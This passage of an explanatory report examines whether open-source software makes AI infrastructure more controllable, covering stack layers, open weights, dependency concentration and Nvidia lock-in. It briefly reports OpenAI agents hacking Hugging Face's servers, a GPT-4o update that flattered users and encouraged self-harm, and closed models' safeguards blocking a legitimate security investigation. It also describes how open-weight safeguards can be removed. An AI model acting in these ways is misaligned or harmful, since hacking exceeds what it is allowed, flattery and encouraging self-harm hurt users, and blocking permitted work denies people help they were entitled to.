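# Does open-source software make AI infrastructure more or less controllable?

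## What is open-source AI infrastructure, and what does controlling it mean?

AI infrastructure is the hardware and software on which organisations train and run AI models. It includes the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic, the programs that divide work among them, and the websites where people download finished models. Much of the software is open source, meaning anyone may read, change and redistribute its source code under its licence. A hospital and a leading AI laboratory may well run some of the same open-source programs.

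Open code can run on anyone's machine. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes internal infrastructure, such as an organisation's own servers, from external infrastructure, such as rented cloud computers and outside model services. Most production systems mix the two. An organisation may therefore have the right to change a program but still depend on a supplier who can switch off the machine it runs on.

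### The layers of the stack

An AI service that answers questions uses several layers of software. Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Microservices*, built such a service on eight rented machines with one Nvidia GPU each, and chose a tool for every layer. Most of their tools are open source, but some of those closest to the GPU are not.

The bottom layer is the GPU, a chip that does thousands of calculations at once. Nvidia keeps its chip designs closed. The driver, which passes work from the operating system to the chip, is partly open. Nvidia publishes the source code of the parts that run inside the core of the Linux operating system. Its driver notes say that Blackwell and newer chips work only with these open parts. Spiria's *Nvidia frees its Linux drivers* (2022) reported that when Nvidia first opened them in May 2022, it kept the CUDA driver and the GPU's built-in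 firmware closed. Nvidia warns that the open and closed parts must come from the same release, so someone who edits the open parts still has to follow Nvidia's schedule for the rest.

The layer above the driver is a programming platform. Nvidia's is CUDA, a set of compilers, libraries and tools. Programmers use it to write GPU kernels, which are small programs that each do one operation on the GPU, such as multiplying matrices. CUDA is partly closed, and its licence limits what users may do with it. AMD's rival platform, ROCm, is mostly open source.

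Few people who build models write GPU kernels themselves. Most describe the model in Python using a framework, which works out the calculations for training and calls the right kernels. PyTorch is the dominant framework, according to *An Open Source Stack for AI Compute* (Nishihara, 2025), and JAX is a popular alternative. Both are open source.

Large jobs need many machines, and many users compete for those machines. An orchestrator assigns jobs to machines, and starts, limits and stops the jobs. Kubernetes, the most widely used, runs each job in containers. A container is a program packed with its dependencies (the other software it needs) and run in isolation on a shared operating system. Researchers often prefer Slurm, especially for training. Both are open source. Many teams add Ray, an open-source program from Nishihara's company Anyscale, to divide a single job into tasks and spread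 them over many GPUs.

Once a model is ready, an inference engine, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang, loads it and uses it to answer requests. Much of these engines' benefit is speed. For instance, vLLM adds new requests to a batch that is already running, so the GPU is seldom idle. A gateway, such as the open-source program NGINX, receives requests from outside and routes them to the engine. An operator can use the gateway to check who is sending requests and to reject some of them.

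The model itself usually comes from a model hub. Most people use the main one, Hugging Face, to download models that others have released. Hugging Face publishes its main programming libraries as open source, but the site is a service that one company runs. People mainly download weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine a model's answers. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of their strongest models.

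An operator can thus assemble nearly everything between CUDA and the model from open code, and meets closed parts at the two ends.

### How open is an open model?

Programmers write code line by line, and others can read it to see what it will do. But a model's weights come from training, and as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, nobody can infer the model's behaviour just by looking at them. For this reason, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* starts from the view that traditional code licences cannot guarantee the freedoms to use, study, share and modify an AI system.

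A user of a closed model sends in text and gets text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines such a model as a hidden procedure that may involve several models and processing before and after them. The user cannot tell which of these produced the answer.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data or full details of how it was trained. To be useful, the release must also include a description of the model's architecture, code to run it, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. Users can then run the model on a private machine with no internet connection and see the probability of every possible next word as well as the one the model picks. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. The licence may still restrict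 these uses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not count Meta's Llama models as open source because they come with restrictive terms and without training code. According to the same report, most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight.

Fully open models, such as Olmo 3 from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, come with their weights, data and code. With the paper *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the training data, code, logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A user can look up the data the model was trained on, trace a piece of its reasoning back to that data, or restart from a checkpoint with different data. Retraining from the beginning is much more expensive. The largest version took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which the team prices at $2.75 million.

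Even with a full release, an outsider cannot prove that the published recipe produced the published model. GPUs round long sums differently depending on the order in which they add the numbers, so two runs of the same recipe end in slightly different weights. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) proposed a further level of openness, "fully auditable", and released a small model whose training anyone can check step by step.

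The definition of open-source AI is disputed. The Open Source Initiative allows developers to leave out some training data, so that open-source AI can exist in fields where they may not legally share it. *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, objects that training data is the source code of a neural network and that a definition that doesn't require it makes no sense. This objection is strong for people who want to study or rebuild a model, but it matters less to those who only want to run one.

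### What does it mean to control a component?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. This definition doesn't specify who has that ability or which part of the system it applies to. Here, a component's controllability means how far a named party can inspect, change, stop, replace and trace it.

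Inspecting a component means examining it to work out what it will do. Engineers can in principle do this for Kubernetes by reading its code, though the code is long. For model weights, they mostly have to run tests.

Changing a component means altering it and running the altered version. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how a Japanese university hospital did this with Open WebUI, a chat interface. The hospital's developers removed web search, image generation and several other functions, and fixed each model's set of tools on the server. They then published their version under terms based on a non-commercial licence, so others may read the code but may not build a business on it. By the usual definition, this version is no longer open source.

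Stopping means halting or limiting a component while it runs. An organisation with its own servers can end a process, disconnect the network or turn off the power. A customer of an online service can stop sending requests, but the service keeps running.

Replacing means swapping one component for another without rebuilding the rest. *Experience Deploying Containerized GenAI Services at an HPC Center* (2025) reports that the staff of one computing centre ran vLLM on AMD's GPUs with nearly the same command that they used for Nvidia's, changing only the container image. It helped that AMD had already built that image, so no one else had to.

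Tracing a component means finding out where it came from, where its copies are, and what people do with them. Openness often helps with tracing a component's origin, because a public project keeps a record of who changed what, but it makes the copies and their uses harder to trace. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer has no central point from which to observe how they use it, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes.

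### Who holds these abilities?

The operator is the organisation that runs the infrastructure and is responsible for what it does. A maintainer is a person or team with the right to accept changes to a project and publish its releases. An owner holds the rights to a component, as Nvidia does to CUDA and Anthropic to its Claude models. A government can give orders to any of these that are subject to its laws.

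Giving users more control over a model may leave its developer with less. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this episode to show what the developer of a closed model can do. OpenAI could replace the model for everyone because users did not have the weights. If they had, they could have declined the update, but some could also have kept the harmful version.

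An owner's safeguards can also conflict with the needs of a legitimate user. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that the models' safeguards blocked the work because it looked like an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, as criminals could also do.

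One party can gain without another losing. For example, when maintainers fix a fault in vLLM, both they and the operators benefit, although the maintainers cannot make anyone install the fix.

### Example: a hospital that runs its own model

A hospital might serve an open-weight model to its staff with vLLM, on Kubernetes and Nvidia GPUs. University Hospital Bonn has a similar system. It runs DeepSeek-R1 with vLLM on a single server with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, though it manages its containers with a simpler tool than Kubernetes. Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) explain in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* that hospitals in many countries do not let staff send clinical data to outside AI services. The Bonn team blocked the system from connecting to the internet, and the system automatically shuts down its containers if a forbidden connection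 becomes possible. After a one-week trial with 22 radiologists, it became a permanent service for the hospital, which has more than 10,000 employees.

A second hospital might instead use a closed model over the internet. This is legal in the United States if the vendor signs an agreement on health data, but it makes the hospital dependent on the vendor, as *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* notes. The table compares what the two hospitals can do.

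| Ability | Hospital running an open-weight model | Hospital calling a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Can read the code of vLLM and Kubernetes and test the weights directly; cannot read CUDA's closed parts and usually not the training data | Sees only what it sends and what comes back |
| Change | Can fine-tune the model, edit the open code and set its own filters | Can change its instructions to the model, and fine-tune it if the vendor offers this |
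| Stop | Can shut down the model at any time | Can stop using the model; the vendor can also cut the hospital off |
| Replace | Can keep one version for years or load another; leaving Nvidia takes more work | Can change vendors; the vendor decides how long each version stays available |
| Trace | Keeps all records of use; often cannot learn what went into the model | Keeps its own records and relies on the vendor for the rest |

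The hospital that runs its own model does better in every row, but the table shows only what it is allowed to do, and some of that takes money and staff. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than twice what the eight GPUs in Bonn hold. A hospital may also lose some accuracy. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* compared models on radiology reports and found that the open-weight models it tested did worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat.

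Nowak and colleagues warn that patient data can still leak from a locally hosted system through a software fault, a wrong setting or a tampered component. Others in the hospital can also restrict what the operator does. The works council in Bonn, which represents employees, agreed to the system only on condition that the hospital did not collect usage statistics to monitor staff, and the data protection officer limited the storage of chats to 30 days. Both conditions protect people by making the system's use harder to trace.

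An organisation can control its AI software without controlling the answers the software produces. The university hospital in Magdeburg runs a Llama model on a single GPU it owns. Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues surveyed the model's users for *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (2026). Of the 91 who completed the questionnaire, 34 criticised the quality of the answers, and a common complaint was false information such as invented references.

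### Two opposed theses

One view is that openness gives control to the people who use the tools. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes this case for model weights. It appeared on July 24, 2026, and by August 3 more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. It argues that an organisation that holds the weights can keep its data private, adapt the model and run it wherever it likes, so no single provider can lock it in. The signatories also argue that openness helps safety, because closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can examine and repair an open one.

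The opposing view is that openness takes control away from anyone who would have to contain the technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a statement on the company's website later that month that it is very difficult to put guardrails on open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. The technical reason, according to Casper and colleagues, is that developers often rely on separate filters to block harmful requests and answers, and anyone who runs the model can switch these off. Further training can also remove the safeguards inside the model. Similarly, the maintainers of Kubernetes cannot refuse their code to anyone.

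The two sides partly agree. Microsoft's co-signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released. Amodei accepts that open weights give customers more control, and he opposes banning them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The two sides disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts that it does in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to build and distribute.

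People also disagree about how much control a closed developer has. Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, argues that the power to revoke access lies in the customer contract, not the model, so it affects only a laboratory's own customers, and dangerous actors were never among them. The claim about dangerous actors seems too strong, since CBS News reported that in 2026 Anthropic found and banned accounts using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Krikorian's argument is strongest when a banned user can switch to an equally capable open model, and much weaker for a model that would be the first of its kind.

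## How much of AI rests on a few shared components?

A hospital that runs its own model chooses vLLM, Kubernetes and a few other programs, which come with thousands of smaller packages that it didn't choose. The packages a developer picks are called direct dependencies, and the packages those need in turn are called transitive dependencies. *Analyzing the Availability of E-Mail Addresses for PyPI Libraries* (2026) cites estimates that open-source components make up 80% to 90% of the code in commercial systems. Few operators could name most of the components they use, yet a fault in a popular package can affect thousands of projects.

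### What one AI stack contains

In April 2026 Cesarano and Monperrus measured how much software an AI system depends on. They assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects covering every step from collecting data to answering requests. They listed the jobs in such a system, including managing training runs and storing finished models, and had a language model propose projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, showed that someone uses it in production. They then checked that every job had at least one project and pinned each project to a released version so others could repeat the count.

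A package manager is a program that works out which dependencies a project needs and installs them. Cesarano and Monperrus used the standard package managers for each programming language, covering six collections of packages that include PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The 48 projects list 4,664 packages as direct dependencies, and following the dependencies of those packages to the end leads to 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages add 309 million. For every line in the projects an operator chose, the operator therefore also gets almost four lines from packages they didn't choose. The operator is free to read all of this code, but one person reading 1,000 lines an hour, full time, would need almost 200 years.

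Most of this code is not specific to AI. Containers, build systems and monitoring tools account for 51 million of the 82.6 million chosen lines and for most of the transitive dependencies. Training and serving both use these tools, so a fault in one tool can affect both. For example, Nvidia publishes container images, and many teams build their training jobs and model servers on the same one. When Nvidia patches that image, it changes the environment of everything built on it. Attackers exploited a shared build tool early in 2026, when they published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models.

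The count is incomplete because package managers record only the dependencies a project declares. It leaves out GPU drivers that load when a program starts and containers' use of the Linux kernel. For components in C and C++, Cesarano and Monperrus recorded only direct dependencies. The undercount is probably worst for the software closest to the GPU, much of which is written in those languages. A container image can also include packages from several sources, and no single list records them all.

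Other features of the method raise the count, because few operators would run all 48 projects and some listed packages may never run. The 11,508 packages therefore describe a plausible complete stack, and a real organisation's list could be much shorter.

### The chance that something goes wrong

Small risks add up over a list this long. Suppose that each of the 11,508 packages has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised in a given year, and that these events are independent. The chance that a particular package stays safe is 0.9999, so the chance that all of them do is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 11,508 times, or about 0.32. The chance of at least one compromise is the remainder:

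1 − 0.9999^11,508 ≈ 0.68, or 68%.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1 in 100,000, the result is about 11%. At the original rate, an operator who runs only 1,000 of the packages faces about 10%.

The assumption that packages are compromised independently is also false, because one person may maintain many packages and many projects use the same build services. An attacker who steals one maintainer's password can alter everything that maintainer publishes. Suppose the packages fall into 115 groups of about 100, and each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being compromised as a whole. The chance of at least one compromise in a year drops from 68% to about 1.1%. The average number of compromised packages per year stays at about 1.15, because each compromise now affects about 100 packages.

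So for a given risk per package, assuming that packages are compromised independently overstates the chance that at least one will be compromised and understates how many will be compromised together. An operator can replace one bad package in an afternoon, but replacing 100 on the same day, while every other operator is trying to do the same, is much harder. Compromises can also spread, since malicious code in one package may steal the passwords that protect another. If this spread adds to each package's own risk, the chance of a first compromise stays at 68%, but more compromises follow it.

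### Three measures of concentration

The simplest way to find out whether AI rests on a few packages is to count how many projects depend on each one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* for 52 open-source language models with code on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code. They searched the code for the lines that load packages and found 482 different packages. The models share a small core of these and differ in the rest. About 60% of the packages appear in only one repository, and 11% appear in more than ten. Two packages that come with the Python language, json and os, each appear in more than 40, as does torch (PyTorch).

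Another measure is the number of active maintainers. A package with thousands of dependents is fragile if only one person maintains it. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) cites a study of 1,932 popular GitHub projects, which found that 16% had been abandoned. New core developers revived 128 of these, but the other 187 did not recover. Anyone had the right to continue those 187 projects from a copy of the code, so they lacked only people willing and able to do the work.

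*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) cites work that combines two measures, PageRank and truck factor, to identify critical projects. PageRank gives a package more weight if important packages depend on it. The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would stall the project. It is a warning sign when a project has a high PageRank and a truck factor of one.

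Economists measure concentration among companies with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of their market shares in percent. Four equal companies give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 100² = 10,000. Squaring makes large companies count for much more than small ones.

*The Structural Role of Software in AI Infrastructure Competition* (강 and 안, 2026), a report from a South Korean software policy institute, puts Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU revenue at about 86%. Nvidia alone contributes 86² = 7,396 to the index, and AMD's 10% and Intel's 4% bring the total to about 7,500. US regulators' 2023 Merger Guidelines define a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, down from 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines. Exceeding the current threshold is legal, but it makes regulators more likely to challenge a merger.

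The three shares add up to 100%, so the 86% doesn't account for the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Futurum Research's *Five Layers of the AI Cake* (2026) estimates that data centres spent $174.7 billion on GPUs in 2025 and $30.9 billion on other accelerators (chips that speed up AI). If Nvidia had 86% of the GPU spending, it had about 73% of the two combined. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts Nvidia's share at over 60%, measured by computing capacity instead of money.

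| What is counted | Nvidia's share | Nvidia's contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from data-centre GPUs | about 86% | about 7,400 |
| Spending on GPUs and other accelerators, 2025 | about 73% | about 5,300 |
| Computing capacity of AI chips | over 60% | over 3,600 |

Nvidia's contribution alone is at least twice the US threshold in every row. The capacity figure is the least exact. *AI Chip Sales* explains that Epoch AI compares chips by their specified peak speed, and that most of its ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

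The dependence is also uneven. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around 25% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from its own chips. The other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia, so their customers usually do too.

### A map of who supplies whom

An index for one market cannot show a company's position in the others. Nvidia, for example, has bought SchedMD, the main developer of Slurm, and has agreed to buy Hugging Face. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) tries to chart the links between organisations across all layers. The team started from 36 model developers and searched Google for news of partnerships, deals and investments in each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract every relationship between two organisations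 from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, the map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The team reviewed 50 random entries by hand. They confirmed 45, could not verify four, and found one error, a deal marked as proposed that was already established.

Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links. The best-connected 10% of companies account for 80% of all relationships. Yet the Herfindahl index for computing hardware is only 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 540 on the scale regulators use. This does not contradict the figure of 7,400, because Cen and colleagues count all relationships equally, whether a chip order is small or worth billions of dollars. They expect that weighting by revenue would give a higher index.

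Links between clusters are a better guide to chokepoints. The team clustered organisations that share many of the same partners, then counted each organisation's partners outside its own cluster. In computing hardware, Nvidia has 165 such partners and AMD, the runner-up, has 48. In models, OpenAI has 213, Google 177 and Anthropic 168. Losing Nvidia would therefore cut far more of these connections than losing any other hardware company, whereas no model developer stands out as much.

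Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures conflict. The share of the top 10% and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality between 0 and 1, have both trended upward. But the inverse of the Herfindahl index, which is higher when concentration is lower, has also risen. These trends can occur together when many small companies join a market, making it more unequal while the largest companies' shares shrink.

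The map would also miss most packages maintained by volunteers, because it relies on public, mostly English-language documents about deals, and such documents seldom cover this kind of software. It can show that a company depends on Nvidia, but not that the same company depends on a package with two maintainers. The count by Cesarano and Monperrus, by contrast, lists the packages but not the chips, cloud contracts or money behind them.

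### One default model hub

Hugging Face, where people get their models, is another shared component. When Nvidia announced its plan to buy the site, its chief executive said Hugging Face had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 200,000 companies (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). These figures show that the site is large, but they don't measure its share of all model downloads.

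The download software gives better evidence of dependence. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, an article by the technology consultancy noze, points out that Hugging Face's client library has huggingface.co as its built-in default address, so developers who request a model by name contact that site unless they specify otherwise. A server that downloads its model each time it starts cannot start while the site is unreachable.

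An operator can easily leave the default by changing a setting called HF_ENDPOINT, which points all of the library's downloads at another address. That address may be the operator's own machine or a mirror, which is a copy of some or all of the hub on another organisation's servers. Either one must have the files. noze warns that people who copy only the weights leave useful things behind. The page that accompanies a model often explains which settings to use and how to run it on particular chips. The page for GLM-5.3, for instance, includes instructions for Huawei's Ascend chips. People other than the model's developer often make the compressed versions that fit on smaller machines, and they keep them in separate repositories.

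noze advises operators to keep a local copy of any model that matters, pin it to one revision and verify its checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. The operator can then keep running the model even if Hugging Face removes it or goes offline. A matching checksum confirms that the file is the one the operator expected, but not how the developer trained the model. The operator also has to watch for corrections, because a pinned copy doesn't update itself.

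Copies protect systems that are already running but do less to secure the supply of new models, since mirrors usually get these from the hub. Still, an operator can leave the hub much more easily than it can leave Nvidia. A developer can publish elsewhere with only storage and a website, but would have to persuade users to look there.

### Do shared components get better care?

Defenders of shared components reply that more people look for faults in a widely used package, and that when its maintainers fix one, every user can get the fix. The study by Liu and colleagues partly supports this. They collected 890 known vulnerabilities, or faults that an attacker could exploit, in the packages that their 52 repositories use. Maintainers had fixed 69% of these before the public learned of them and fixed another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days, or 15 days for the most serious. The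 other 3% remained unfixed, and these were in less popular projects. The median project with a fixed fault had about 63,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, compared with 13,000 for those with an unfixed fault. Repair can also be efficient, as when one release of TensorFlow, Google's framework, fixed 117 minor faults.

The same study gives less support to the idea that faults are found quickly when many people can read the code. Half of the vulnerabilities existed for more than 56 months before anyone disclosed them. An earlier study of Python packages in general found a median of 39 months. PyTorch, which almost every repository uses, had a critical fault in all versions up to 2.5.1 that allowed a malicious weights file to run an attacker's code through a loading method people had considered safe.

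A fix also protects only the projects that install it. Of the 33 repositories with a file listing their package versions, 25 allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability. Only nine of the 52 had accepted any change to address a vulnerability, although those that updated a package usually did so within about 11 days of the fix. These figures may exaggerate the danger. Liu and colleagues counted a range of versions as vulnerable if it included any faulty one, even though a new installation would normally use the latest. A model may also never use the faulty part of a package. Many of the repositories are several years old, so companies with security staff may do better.

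Three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, account for 71% of the 890 vulnerabilities, and Liu and colleagues regard them as likely chokepoints. But that share could reflect closer inspection as easily as worse code. Across all packages, the study found no significant link between how many repositories use a package and how many known vulnerabilities it has.

A better study would compare packages that are similar in function, size and age but have very different numbers of dependents. For each package, researchers would need the time from a fault's introduction to its discovery, from discovery to the fix, and from the fix to its installation on working systems. Public records cover the first two reasonably well. Only operators know the third, and few publish it. If the total time is clearly shorter for widely used packages, sharing makes the average operator safer. The comparison would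 have to include deliberate attacks as well as accidental faults, because a popular package is a more valuable target.

Even with a clear result, people would still disagree about whether having fewer failures is worth the risk of simultaneous ones. Ten hospitals that use the same well-maintained package may each suffer fewer failures than ten that use different, neglected ones. But when the shared package fails, all ten hospitals fail on the same day, and none can take the others' patients. Someone who cares mainly about the average operator could reasonably accept that trade, while a government responsible for all ten hospitals might not. We could judge how much weight the government's worry deserves by looking at how large past simultaneous failures were and how long operators took to recover.

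## Does open software free AI users from the maker of their chips?

Nvidia's hold on the market for AI chips would matter less if its customers could easily switch to another maker's chips. These customers run mostly open software, which they are free to adapt to other chips. How much work this takes depends on how many of the software layers between the program and the chip belong to Nvidia.

### One multiplication, from PyTorch to the chip

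Language models spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A PyTorch programmer writes this operation in one line, torch.matmul(a, b). The table shows the layers that line passes through on a recent Nvidia GPU, from top to bottom.

| Layer | What it does | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Checks the size and number format of the matrices and calls a library for the chip that holds them | Open |
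| cuBLAS | Picks a ready-made kernel that suits the matrices and the chip | Closed |
| CUDA driver | Loads the kernel and puts the job in the GPU's queue | Closed |
| Driver parts inside Linux | Set up the GPU's memory and queues | Open |
| Firmware | Starts and manages the chip, using small processors on the chip itself | Closed |
| GPU | Multiplies the matrices | Closed design |

cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, determines most of how the multiplication is done. In *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*, Yadav, Zhao and Kumar (2026) describe cuBLAS and cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network operations, as closed source, and say that users cannot customise cuDNN's kernels. An open framework can still come with these libraries because each part keeps its own licence. Nvidia's *End User License Agreement* (2025) lets developers distribute the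 compiled cuBLAS files with their applications, but not the source code.

An operator who gets a wrong or slow result can therefore read the PyTorch code involved but can only run tests on cuBLAS. Yadav and colleagues found a slow result on Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000. With one 16-bit number format, cuBLAS performed 310 trillion operations per second, while a kernel written in the open-source language Triton performed 378 trillion, 22% more. They suspect that Nvidia has not fully tuned cuBLAS for this chip. Users can switch to the Triton kernel, but only Nvidia can fix cuBLAS.

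PyTorch has its own way to avoid Nvidia's closed cuBLAS library. Its torch.compile command starts TorchInductor, an open compiler that can write Triton kernels for a model's operations. Triton's compiler, also open, turns the kernels into PTX, an intermediate code for Nvidia GPUs. A closed program from the CUDA toolkit then turns the PTX into instructions for the particular chip. This route still needs Nvidia's closed tools, driver and firmware.

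Open code can tie its users to Nvidia too. The inference engine vLLM relies on outside libraries for attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier parts of a text against each other. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren et al., 2025) describes two of them. FlashAttention is open source, but most of its more than 70,000 lines are written in Nvidia's CUDA. FlashInfer is only partly open, depends on many proprietary binary files and runs only on recent Nvidia hardware. A hospital may read and edit all of FlashAttention, but someone would have to convert or rewrite the CUDA code before it could run on another maker's chip.

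### What Nvidia's licence forbids

NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), which covers the driver and release 13.3 of the CUDA toolkit, bans reverse engineering of the toolkit, as many commercial licences do. More unusually, it also bars users from taking apart any part of the toolkit's output "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform".

SDK stands for software development kit, which here means the CUDA toolkit. Its output is the code that Nvidia's compiler makes from a programmer's source code. Under this clause, a company that has only the compiled version of a CUDA program may not decompile it to convert it to run on an AMD GPU.

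Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reported that a software engineer, Longhorn, noticed the clause in the files installed with CUDA 11.6 and later. The clause was absent from versions 11.4 and 11.5. The article suggests that Nvidia was aiming at ZLUDA, which runs compiled CUDA software on other chips, and at some Chinese GPU makers.

The clause doesn't stop developers from recompiling their own source code. The same licence says that developers hold the rights to their applications, so they can convert the source and compile it with AMD's tools. They can also write a new kernel in Triton. Users of open-source software can make these changes themselves because they have the source code, while a customer with only a compiled program has to ask the vendor.

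Another clause, which is harder to interpret, licenses the toolkit only for developing applications that run on systems with Nvidia GPUs. Read strictly, it could rule out using Nvidia's tools to develop a program for AMD GPUs, even if the developer wrote every line of it.

Unlike open-source maintainers, Nvidia can also end its licence agreement if it decides to stop providing the toolkit in a country or considers continued use no longer commercially viable. Users must then stop using the toolkit and destroy their copies, though applications they have already distributed are unaffected. A copy on a private server would probably keep running, so Nvidia might need to go to court to enforce the termination.

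A hospital that uses the toolkit is also responsible for the results of code it cannot read. Nvidia states that it has not tested or certified the toolkit for systems whose failure could endanger life, including medical ones, and it limits its total liability to $10.

### Ways to leave Nvidia, and what they cost

An operator with the source code of a CUDA program can convert it to run on AMD chips. AMD's software platform, ROCm, includes HIP, a programming layer that closely resembles CUDA, and HIPify, a tool that converts CUDA source code into HIP. Ringlein and colleagues note that the AMD version of FlashAttention is a fork that uses HIPify and adds improvements for AMD's chips. The main burdens are keeping two versions up to date and tuning the converted one. Yadav and colleagues cite studies in which hand-tuned kernels lost 20% to 50% of their performance on a different chip design until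 someone retuned them.

An operator without a CUDA program's source code could try a compatibility layer such as ZLUDA. It takes the place of Nvidia's libraries when the program starts, and translates the program's PTX into instructions for another GPU. The operator doesn't have to change the program, but the layer's developers have to keep up with each new CUDA release. The operator also has to consider whether the translation breaches Nvidia's licence.

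Triton, an open-source project developed by OpenAI, lets programmers write a kernel once and compile it for several makes of chip, including Nvidia's and AMD's. A programmer describes what to do with blocks of numbers, and the compiler decides how to divide the work among the GPU's processors and memory. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) announced that OpenAI is using Triton with ROCm to optimise its GPT models for AMD's MI455X GPUs. To switch to Triton, programmers have to rewrite existing CUDA kernels and tune the new ones for each chip.

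Users who never write kernels can stay with PyTorch and let a chipmaker connect it to the hardware. Google's TorchTPU does this for its TPU chips, and Amazon's TorchNeuron does it for its Trainium chips. The chipmaker does most of the work. PyTorch has almost 200 operations in its core set and more than 540 in its full set (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Triton for MTIA*). A model that uses an operation the chipmaker hasn't implemented may fail or run slowly.

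Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* reports that TPUs can now run PyTorch models natively and that Meta uses them in production. Google and Amazon mainly offer their own AI chips through their clouds. A hospital that moved to one of those clouds would depend on the cloud company instead of Nvidia.

### Moving 16 kernels to a very different chip

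Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs work in similar ways, so moving code between them is a fairly easy test of portability. Meta's engineers tried a harder test with MTIA-2i, a chip Meta designed to run trained models. It has a grid of 64 processing elements. A GPU runs many threads that each work on their own numbers, whereas small processors on MTIA-2i send commands to specialised units that each handle a whole block of numbers. Programs also have to manage on-chip memory more explicitly than on a GPU.

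Zhu and colleagues could reuse the part of Triton that reads a programmer's code, but they had to write a new compiler to produce instructions for MTIA-2i. They then ported 16 Triton kernels from GPUs, including complex attention kernels. Eleven worked directly and were fast enough to use.

Some kernels relied on behaviour that Triton does not guarantee. When a kernel tells Triton to skip certain numbers while loading a block, some GPUs fill the gaps with zeros, but Meta's MTIA-2i chip left whatever was already in memory. This caused wrong results and attempts to read the wrong memory locations. Meta's engineers fixed the kernels and confirmed that they still worked on GPUs.

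The other five kernels needed rewriting, for three different reasons:

- Two calculated memory addresses in a way that wrapped around at the end of a block. The compiler could not match this to the chip's fast memory-transfer hardware. The engineers made small changes, and the new versions also run on GPUs.
- One gave results outside the accepted margin of error, because MTIA-2i and GPUs treat mixtures of number formats differently. Stating the conversions explicitly in the code fixed it.
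- The last two were so complex that the compiler alone could not make them fast. The engineers rewrote them for MTIA-2i, for instance by stating which data to keep on the chip and reuse.

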